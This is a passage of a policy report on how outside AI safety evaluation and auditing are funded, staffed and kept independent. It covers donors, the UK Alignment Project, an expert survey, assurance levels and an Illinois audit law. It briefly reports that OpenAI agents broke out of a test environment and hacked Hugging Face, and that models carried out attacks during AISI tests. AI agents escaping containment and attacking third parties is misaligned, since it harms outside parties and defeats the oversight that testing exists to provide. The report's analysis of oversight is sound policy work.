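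An incident in July 2026 supports his main point. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a laboratory with a large grant from Coefficient, and that three of their researchers spent six days on its premises. Donors had already paid for the expertise, so it was ready when OpenAI needed it. But no donor could have got the researchers in if OpenAI had refused.

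To stay independent, METR publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its rule on donations used to be looser. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests, and a displeased company could withdraw that access.

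An evaluator that stays independent of developers can end up depending on a donor. SFF and Schmidt Sciences together expect to give less than a tenth as much in 2026 as Coefficient. An evaluator that lost Coefficient's support would have trouble replacing it, so it has a reason to study what Coefficient cares about and to hesitate before criticising it. Some organisations reduce this risk by raising money from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research nonprofit's main supporters. But Moskovitz now gives through both Coefficient and SFF, so grants from the two may come from the same person's money.

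Coefficient's own appeal, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, says that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, is not well placed to support some areas and organisations.

The public also has little say and often little information. Manifund found that Coefficient's database omitted the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood and the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute, although Coefficient had announced all three elsewhere. Longview reports on its private funds only to their donors, and explains in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that this lets the funds support confidential or riskier projects. Secrecy may be right for a study of pathogens, but it is harder to justify for a grant's size or recipient.

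Public bodies are sometimes no more open than philanthropic funders. American officials, for example, stopped CAISI from publishing its reports. But members of Congress could demand to know why, while nobody has a comparable right to question Coefficient about a testing project it turned down.

Donors can also change their minds quickly, so an evaluator planning a three-year study can't rely on their funding. In March 2026 Berger wrote that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to nearly triple. A cut could come just as fast. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5 million to $6 million a year, mostly in small grants, gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. SFF expected to give $2 million to $4 million through one part of its 2026 round and recommended $31 million. Its managers admitted that the process had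 caused confusion and delays, and that they had not forwarded some applications SFF's evaluators had recommended.

Donors with a stake in AI companies may become the hardest problem. Smith cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, enough for roughly $40 billion of giving a year. Most of it would go to other causes, but even a small share would far exceed the present budget for AI safety. Chen (2026) reports in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

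TNW argues that if money for checking AI companies comes from their shares, it will shrink when those shares fall, which is when the case for checking gets stronger. This is only partly right, because a slump might slow the development of new models and so reduce the need for tests, as one of the people Chen consulted suggested. But models already in use would still need monitoring, and a company short of cash might well cut its own safety staff first.

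A bigger worry when share prices are high is that an employee who gives some Anthropic shares to a fund and keeps others loses money if one of the fund's grantees finds something alarming in Anthropic's next model. The grantee can know this without the employee pressuring anyone. AVERI accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier companies, though not from executives, and Brundage says these donors want more accountability. He may well be right, and AVERI doesn't audit anyone. It also takes money from an AI insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, which writes its own standards and wants audits to check that its customers follow them.

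Some funders have begun to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies as well as making grants. In October 2026 it said that it would by default give the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy work affects. The rule doesn't cover what its donors own privately, and Chen suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth invested in AI.

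Personal ties are harder to remove in such a small field. METR discloses in *Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who once advised METR without pay, is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Readers of METR's work on Anthropic can therefore take those ties into account. Pooled funds make such disclosure harder. METR can refuse a donation from an Anthropic engineer, but it also accepts grants from Longview's pooled funds, and if the engineer gives to one of those, METR may never learn whose money it received.

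## How governments, companies and foundations fund research together

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, through which governments, AI companies, foundations and investors jointly fund alignment research. This research looks for ways to build AI that does what people intend and stays under human control. A developer can't show that a powerful model will behave well if nobody knows how to make it do so or how to check. Most alignment research isn't itself assurance, though, because it doesn't test a model about to go on sale.

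### What each backer brings

The fund opened with just over £15 million, a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

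The backers include AISI itself, two British research agencies, the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Schmidt Sciences and several investors. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have also joined. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million of computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which gives no figure for Anthropic's contribution. OpenAI added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in February 2026. Universities and nonprofits receive grants, while private investors can offer companies venture capital.

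AISI's researchers advise applicants and grantees. Outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a researcher at Google DeepMind, advise on the fund's direction.

The Alignment Project seems to work more like a shared list of proposals from which each backer can choose than a single fund. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, and funders can also set their own terms. For example, Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its projects were funded through a Canadian research programme.

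### Who chooses the questions and the projects

AISI wrote the research agenda, which covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt and how to design systems that don't attempt them. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought other AI safety researchers underrated.

The agenda gives the most detail on subjects that AISI's teams and their collaborators had already studied. One is "debate", in which AI models argue against each other so that a less capable judge can spot their mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, had helped develop the theory behind it. AISI told applicants not to treat the extra detail as a sign of importance and offered to consider ideas outside the agenda. Even so, a newcomer would find it easier to write a proposal on a subject for which the agenda lists open problems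 than on one it covers in a short paragraph.

Applicants first sent a short outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and 200 on the budget. AISI's researchers shortlisted an outline only if they judged it relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and thought the team could deliver. AISI then assigned each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", who spent three or four weeks helping to improve the plan. A panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. The panel excluded the sponsors to stop them from arguing for projects they had helped to write, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

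More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's researchers rejected seven in every eight before the independent panel saw any, leaving a shortlist of 101. Under the published timetable, they had only a week to do this. AISI funded 60 applications, about 7% of the total and 59% of the shortlist.

Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, though that average may include computing credits as well as cash. Capacity's *OpenAI, Microsoft boost UK alignment project* reports that the 60 projects are spread across eight countries.

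Grantees normally receive the money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers, but a small nonprofit has to cover the first month's salaries itself and has much less freedom than Epoch does with its general support from Coefficient.

### Why there was no second round in the summer

In February 2026, AISI said that applications for another round would open that summer. By August, AISI was saying on *The Alignment Project* website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

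AISI gave no reason in that notice, but the fund had lost some of the people who ran it. In June, Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team announced that they were founding the nonprofit Resolution. Coefficient later gave Resolution a single grant of $160 million, more than four times the value of the whole Alignment Project.

The departures support Coefficient chief executive Alexander Berger's claim that government institutes struggle to keep staff, although AISI's technical team has grown overall. Coefficient now funds the work of people who left. The public may still benefit, since Resolution intends to publish openly by default. But a grants programme needs people who can judge proposals, and a foundation that hires or funds those people can unintentionally weaken the programme.

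### What the research could add to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Two of the 60 projects show what alignment research might add to such an argument.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone. The system also tracks where its information came from and how trustworthy each source is.

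If this works, an auditor could read why the system reached a conclusion. It could also make other tests more reliable, because testers already use one AI model to grade another's answers and need to know that the grader is honest. The developer would still have to show that the written reasoning actually led to the answer, because a model can write a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way.

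Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Existing optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped develop a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a larger scale and check whether it can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

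This could help a developer argue that a new model is comparably safe to one that has already passed its tests, which would exempt it from outside evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice. Evidence that the training method reliably produces similar results would strengthen that comparison. But developers would have to adopt the new optimiser to use that evidence, and they won't if it makes their models worse or much more expensive.

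### The companies' own fund

The imagined university team with the uplift study would struggle to get money from the Alignment Project, which focuses mainly on AI systems that misbehave rather than on people who misuse them. AISI's Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, was a better fit. AISI's *Grants* lists misuse among the fund's subjects and gives a limit of £200,000 per project.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic funders. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total at more than $10 million. In 2025 the fund gave over $5 million to 11 organisations, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The average grant was about $450,000 (roughly £340,000), about a quarter less than the Alignment Project's average. The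 success rate, at up to 11%, was somewhat higher than the Alignment Project's.

Much of this money goes directly to assurance methods. SecureBio is building tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools, and Nemesys Insights is running another uplift study. Joint funding makes sense for this work because the companies split the cost of evidence they can all use. But $10 million is very little for four of the richest AI developers, especially since philanthropists supplied part of it.

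The fund's independence has also weakened. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund when it invited these proposals in late 2024. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, took over. One of the fund's grantees, Apollo Research, looks for deception in the kind of models those companies sell. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles.

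### Does company money change the questions?

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence how AISI selected projects and only let AISI fund more of the projects it had already vetted.

The dates largely support this. AISI published its agenda in July 2025. In November, Irving (2025) wrote that his team had found about 100 very promising applications and needed another £13 million to £17 million to fund them. OpenAI announced its grant three months later, so it can hardly have shaped the questions for that round. At the average award, its money paid for about 12 projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded.

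The timing is less reassuring about Amazon and Anthropic, because they backed the fund from the start. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, so a company could decline to pay for a project it disliked. Another backer could fund that project only if it had money left.

AISI has some safeguards against conflicts of interest. Reviewers had to take conflicts into account from the first stage, and the criteria and the list of winners are public. A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer OpenAI's grant. The rule on publication is the weakest, because any restrictions depend on the funder and the project. Researchers whose results might embarrass a backer should be assured before they start that the backer can't block publication. AISI could also bar AI developers from scoring applications and say which backer paid for which project.

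Advisers, like companies, could be a source of bias. Bengio advises the fund, and one of its grants went to LawZero, which he founded. His role was to guide the research direction, not to choose which projects to fund, and LawZero's Scientist AI may well have deserved the money. It would still help if AISI explained how it handled the conflict of interest.

A company can also influence research by paying for the kinds it prefers. OpenAI argued that its own staff are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, and that outsiders are valuable for exploratory and theoretical ideas. A good argument for this division is that outsiders may find something useful if the companies' present methods fail, but it leaves the companies to do most of the research on their most powerful models. Resolution's founders, who also favour theory, chose to stay outside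 the AI companies partly because, if they find that alignment is harder than hoped, it is "easier to be loud from the outside".

Capacity reports that some in the industry warned against relying too much on foreign technology companies. It quotes the head of Civo, a British cloud provider that competes with Amazon and Microsoft and so has a commercial interest in making this argument.

### Asking experts to rank the research

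AISI's five criteria help reviewers judge a proposal, but they do not show whether its topic is more important than another. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to measure this directly. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person rated only areas they knew.

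The experts used a five-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area. The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The statement on tractability was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The table shows the five highest scores and three other areas for comparison.

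| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Experts rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
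| Tests of cyber ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Better evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14 to 15 |
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

The exact order of the areas means little, because the top one would have fallen to third place if one of the three people who rated its importance had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree". The survey also recruited mainly people who had written important papers in each area, and they naturally tend to think their own subject is important and underfunded. The responses were anonymous, so nobody can check how much this affected the results.

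The broader pattern is more believable. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and the experts agreed most about such areas. That supports spending more on assurance methods, although the survey predates the past year and a half of AI progress.

Theoretical work ranked near the bottom in the survey, including research on how optimisers behave, which is close to Silverstein and Ganguli's work. AISI may still have been right to fund them, because it was looking for subjects that other researchers underrate, and a poll of researchers is a poor way to find those. The survey's measure of tractability also counts against any idea that needs more than two years to show results. A poll is more useful for deciding which practical gaps to fill soon.

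O'Brien and colleagues recommend spending sums below $10 million on independent tests for dangerous abilities, tools for overseeing AI and places to test how several agents interact. A foundation or a joint fund could pay for these within two years. The experts they surveyed rated several kinds of security work as very important, including protecting models' weights from theft and checking that nobody has tampered with the hardware or software used to build them, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. For some of this work, O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes costing more than $10 million and lasting two to five years.

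Governments are better suited than most foundations to programmes of that size, and their intelligence agencies know how foreign spies would try to steal a model. But companies already have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, so public money should go first to things they can share, such as secure hardware and common standards.

The survey also recommends subsidising researchers' access to frontier models. One respondent wanted future support to help independent researchers and university laboratories work with the most advanced models. OpenAI said this kind of research was difficult for outsiders. Governments could pay for the computing, but the companies would still have to give researchers access to the models.

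## How independent auditors are trained, certified and checked

A hospital that can't judge whether an AI system is safe usually can't judge the system's auditor either, because both judgements require the same expertise. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers can't be sure of their quality even after paying for them. A careless audit of the imagined developer's claim about pathogens would look much like a careful one unless somebody used the model in an attack. If buyers can't tell careless auditors from careful ones, the careless ones can win work by charging less.

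The EU's Code of Practice calls for qualified evaluators, so regulators need a way to tell who is qualified. Patients can rely on a medical regulator to license doctors, but AI auditing has no equivalent yet. The field is also very small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

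### Britain's plan for an auditing profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government tried to make outside assurance more trustworthy. It valued the British assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 (measured as gross value added), with 524 companies and about 12,500 workers. The government thought the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed the barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so its total value is a poor measure of how much outside checking goes on.

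The UK government's roadmap identifies four obstacles: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Buyers had few ways to judge quality. Some training bodies offered certificates in AI assurance, but the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited none of those bodies. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

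Skilled auditors were hard to find because the job can require knowledge of machine learning, law and a particular industry. The Alan Turing Institute, which studied auditors' skills for the government, found that firms mostly trained their own staff because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. Some clients withheld information that auditors needed, often to protect commercial secrets. Others didn't know what an auditor needed and risked handing over too much. Firms had little commercial reason to develop new methods, and few places to work on them with the companies building the models.

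The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. It could support professional credentials for individual auditors, like those of lawyers and dentists. It could have methods certified, so that, for example, a firm's procedure for finding bias in hiring software carried a quality mark. Or it could rely on the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) to accredit whole firms.

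It chose professional credentials first, mainly because the other two remedies depend on technical standards that were still few and new. Certifying a method too early could falsely suggest that experts agree on it and discourage firms from improving it. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. UKAS was already running a pilot for organisations that certify AI management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. But that standard covers how a company manages its AI work, so a company could meet it and still build a dangerous model.

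The government's reasoning is sound, though an examination for auditors also needs some agreement on what good auditing is. A code of ethics needs less agreement, since a profession can forbid auditors to hold shares in their clients before anyone has settled how to measure uplift. Auditors could also borrow from accountancy in the meantime. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) notes that an international standard, ISAE 3000, can already apply to AI assurance, although people disagree about whether it is enough. ICAEW is an accountants' body and has an interest in the answer, since its members already know that standard.

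### The consortium and the fund

The consortium meant to build the profession started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills different jobs require, and a map of the information auditors need from clients. A certification scheme would come later and probably begin with auditors. On that timetable, nobody is likely to hold the new credential before the second half of 2027.

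Both organisations have interests of their own. techUK leads the consortium's industry group and represents companies that build, buy and use AI, many of which auditors will one day examine. BCS already offers a certificate in the ethical building of AI. Such interests are hard to avoid, because a new profession needs people who know the work. But when the consortium decides what clients must show their auditors, it will need to hear from people who rely on audits as well as those who undergo them.

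The government promised to open the first round of applications to its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in spring 2026. In January it announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract notice from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, records a payment of £10.5 million before tax for four years' work from April 2026. The department awarded the contract without competition because it considered NPL the only technically suitable supplier.

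The announcements do not make clear whether the £10.5 million came out of the £11 million. If it did, about £500,000 remains for everyone else. In late July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) described the fund as active but named no grants.

A measurement laboratory is a sensible place to work on testing methods, and the centre's job includes helping companies develop and check new assurance tools. That could benefit small auditing firms more than scattered grants would. But the contract requires only three research outputs a year, which is undemanding for about £2.6 million a year.

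### Four levels of assurance

Buyers can learn something about an auditor from a credential, but they also need to know how closely the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. Many of these researchers work for organisations that test frontier models or want more audits, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, so they would gain from greater demand for audits. Their scheme is still useful because auditors who use it must state what their work could have missed.

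The costs below are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues. They forecast the dates in January 2026, assuming for the two highest levels that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Length of the work | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| 2. Moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
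| 3. High assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors use the model through an interface much like a customer's, but they can try several versions, switch off the safety classifiers and read the model's written reasoning. They also see a few internal documents and interview key staff. This should reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and safeguards that plainly don't work. It won't reveal deception by the company, because the auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. A good result means the auditors found no glaring problem in one system, and it goes out of date quickly.

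Auditors at level 2 rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see some of the model's inner workings, samples of the training and testing logs, and records of how the company made its decisions. They repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model on sale is the one they examined. They can catch negligence, a gap between policy and practice, or a company that reports only its best results. They could still miss a skilled fraud or a problem in records they didn't sample.

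Level 3 gives auditors full access to the models and the authority to examine any system or decision. They stay for years, read internal messages about safety and watch the company make major decisions. They should be able to detect a large secret training run by accounting for the company's computing power. Most concealment would fail, but the company might have tampered with the monitoring equipment, so someone who believed it would exploit any chance to cheat still couldn't rely on this level when the stakes were very high.

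At Level 4, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do it. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, though an entirely new way of cheating might still work. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and suggest that it could one day verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

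They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They want certificates at every level to lapse when the facts behind them change, for instance when the company alters the model's safeguards.

A high level of assurance doesn't mean a model is safe. An auditor at level 4 could establish almost beyond doubt that a company kept to its own risk threshold, even if that threshold was far too lax.

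### The same claim at two levels

Suppose the imagined developer hires auditors to check its claim about pathogens, which rests mainly on the uplift study.

For a level 1 audit, the auditors might spend three weeks asking the model their own biology questions and trying to get around its safeguards, and they would read a summary of the company's study. If all went well, they could report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the model gives substantial help. They wouldn't know whether the company had run the study twice and kept the better result, or had given participants only an afternoon to learn how to use the model.

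With four months and level 2 access, the auditors could read the study's full plan, re-mark a sample of the participants' work, and ask staff what other studies the company had run. The training schedule would show whether participants had enough practice. A discarded study would probably turn up in the testing logs or in an interview, unless the company had deleted the records and its staff were willing to lie. They could then report that they had confirmed the company's result from the original data and that the company had followed its own procedure for approving the release.

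The second report is much more useful to a regulator, but it could cost two or three times as much, and the developer may have launched a new model before the auditors finish. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing new models as they appear, and examining slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. Auditors who already knew the company could then check each release faster.

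### What Illinois requires

Illinois is about to create steady demand for these audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, campaigners had also pushed for audits in California and New York, but neither law ended up requiring them.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has written and followed a safety framework and published the required reports on new models. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day, so some of the first auditors may examine rules that a company has barely begun to use.

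The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, says legislators clarified the auditor's qualifications to address concerns from Anthropic and others.

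The qualifications are still loose. An auditor needs no licence, examination or approval from the state. An accounting firm that had hired two former AI engineers might well qualify. The Act doesn't limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, or make an auditor wait before taking a job with a former client. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing that the Act doesn't define. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough to use.

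The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes. The Act doesn't explicitly require access to the model, so an auditor could perhaps complete the audit by reading documents and interviewing staff. In the pathogen example, such an audit could show that the company ran the uplift study it had promised, but the auditor wouldn't have to assess whether the company's threshold was too high.

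Illinois officials will also find it hard to judge the auditors' work. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the report and can keep the redactions even if they ask to see more. The Act contains no penalty for auditors. If the Attorney General thinks an auditor was incompetent, the state can argue that the developer failed to get a proper audit and seek a penalty against the developer of up to $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one.

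Some of the Act's requirements should help, though. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, name everyone who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that a personal signature improves the work. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must also report every year and can recommend changes to the Act. By then it will have the first audits to learn from and could propose a proper test of auditors' competence.

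### Who pays the auditor

Philanthropic grants and payments from developers currently fund most outside assessment of frontier AI. Grants can leave an evaluator dependent on a donor, but a developer that pays its own auditor creates a more direct conflict of interest. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which removes the crudest form of this conflict. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client, and may also need the client's goodwill to get access to its next model.

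Having many clients would reduce this pressure. In other fields, auditors' independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, which would be difficult in an industry with so few leading companies. It could take on other work, but selling advice to the same developers would create a new conflict of interest.

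Insurers could pay for audits instead. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to want an honest audit, and Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention. However, an insurer mainly cares about losses it has agreed to cover. No insurer could pay for a global epidemic, so policies would cap or exclude that loss, and insurers' auditors would have little reason to examine the risk from pathogens closely. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for the ordinary risks of using AI products.

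Large customers, such as banks and hospitals, could also share the cost. They would want to know whether the model works reliably in their own business, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

The best option is probably a levy on developers that a regulator or an independent body uses to hire auditors. Developers would still bear the cost but couldn't choose their auditors or threaten to replace them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a similar arrangement for pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

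That experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered. Measuring a chimney's emissions again is also much easier than checking a judgement about uplift. But the experiment is still better evidence than there is for the alternatives. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering its Act, and its legislature could extend that fee to pay for the audits.

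A levy has its own danger, because auditors who depend on the government for work may try to please it. The White House's informal control over releases in 2026 makes that a serious concern. An official who disliked a company could assign it the harshest approved auditor. Choosing auditors at random from an approved list would make this harder, though someone would still control who got onto the list.

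### Checking the auditors

American accountancy faced a similar problem after the Enron scandal, so Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a comparable nonprofit body for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A government would approve its standards, but the body could attract experts by paying more than government salaries. Some proposals go further and would have governments license private verifiers.

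Such a body could ask a second auditor, with the same access, to repeat some audits. This is the most direct answer to the problem of credence goods, because a hospital could see how often a firm's conclusions held up without having to understand the audits. Repeating one audit in ten would add roughly a tenth to the total bill. It would also let more people see developers' secrets, which developers would surely resist.

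The new body would have trouble finding independent staff. Many experts own shares in frontier developers, and former employees of a private company can't always sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members own them if they disclosed it. Recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction. These compromises are reasonable while the field is small, and the oversight body should tighten them as more people qualify. University researchers could fill some of the gap, since many already have the technical skills.

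For now, evaluators largely set their own rules. In December 2025 METR, RAND, AVERI and several others founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which recommends a standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. The standard is a good start, but it has the same weakness as a developer's safety framework, since the people who wrote it must also follow it.

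Auditors also face legal risks. If a critical report caused a developer's share price to fall, the developer might sue, and defending the case could cost far more than the auditor's fee. Auditors might therefore refuse to audit the most dangerous models. Legal protection for honest work would help, but it should not cover negligence, because the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few penalties for bad work when an auditor has no licence to lose.

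### Testing without permission

Some researchers test models through ordinary accounts, without a contract or the developer's consent. This may break terms of service that companies wrote to stop misuse. Brundage and colleagues warn that researchers may avoid this work, or keep quiet about their findings, for fear that a company will close their accounts or sue them.

Outsiders can test some safeguards better than an official auditor can. For example, a developer may try to detect people who split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces and spread the pieces over several accounts. An auditor whose accounts get special treatment can't find out whether the detection works. Outsiders can also choose their own questions, including ones that neither the developer nor a large donor wants to pay for.

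*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, supported a "safe harbor" for outside evaluators, a rule that protects them if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith researchers from both lawsuits and account bans if they test under published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, someone would decide afterwards whether the researchers had met these conditions. Companies could promise much of this without a law, as many software firms already do for people who report security flaws.

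A safe harbour could still let a company block an answer or suspend an account while it investigates, since the company often can't tell a researcher from a criminal posing as one when a suspicious question arrives. It would only have to restore the account once the researcher had shown that the work was legitimate.

Model tests involving pathogens need stricter rules because a successful test could give the researcher dangerous instructions. It would be reasonable to require these researchers to register with a safety institute first, but someone checking a model for ethnic bias shouldn't need permission. No safe harbour should excuse harm to third parties, such as the attacks that models carried out during AISI's tests in July 2026.

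Illinois's Act protects a developer's safety staff when they report serious dangers, and it lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. But it doesn't protect outside researchers who make such reports from losing their accounts or being sued.

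## How sector regulators gather evidence on AI in use

Sector regulators, such as the agencies that oversee medicines or banks, are responsible for many products built on AI models, and they need evidence about how each one works for the people who use it. A start-up might build a note-taking tool for doctors on the imagined developer's model, and a bank might use the same model to guide customers through a mortgage application. An auditor could confirm everything the developer claims about pathogens without learning whether the model can safely write up a doctor's appointment.

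### Why a test of the model isn't enough

People who test frontier models are mostly specialists, and many of them are trying to make the model misbehave, whereas the note-taking tool's users are busy doctors who want it to work. Testers usually type their questions, but the tool has to work from a recording in which the patient may mumble or get the name of a drug wrong. In a clinic, an error can enter the patient's record, where another doctor may rely on it months later. Whether it does depends on how carefully the first doctor reads the note before signing it, which can't be measured by testing the model alone.

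Most of the bank's customers can't tell good mortgage advice from bad, whereas a doctor who was in the room can correct a bad note. If the bank's model makes the same small mistake with everyone, thousands of households could each lose money before anybody notices a pattern.

### Testing a medical product before approval

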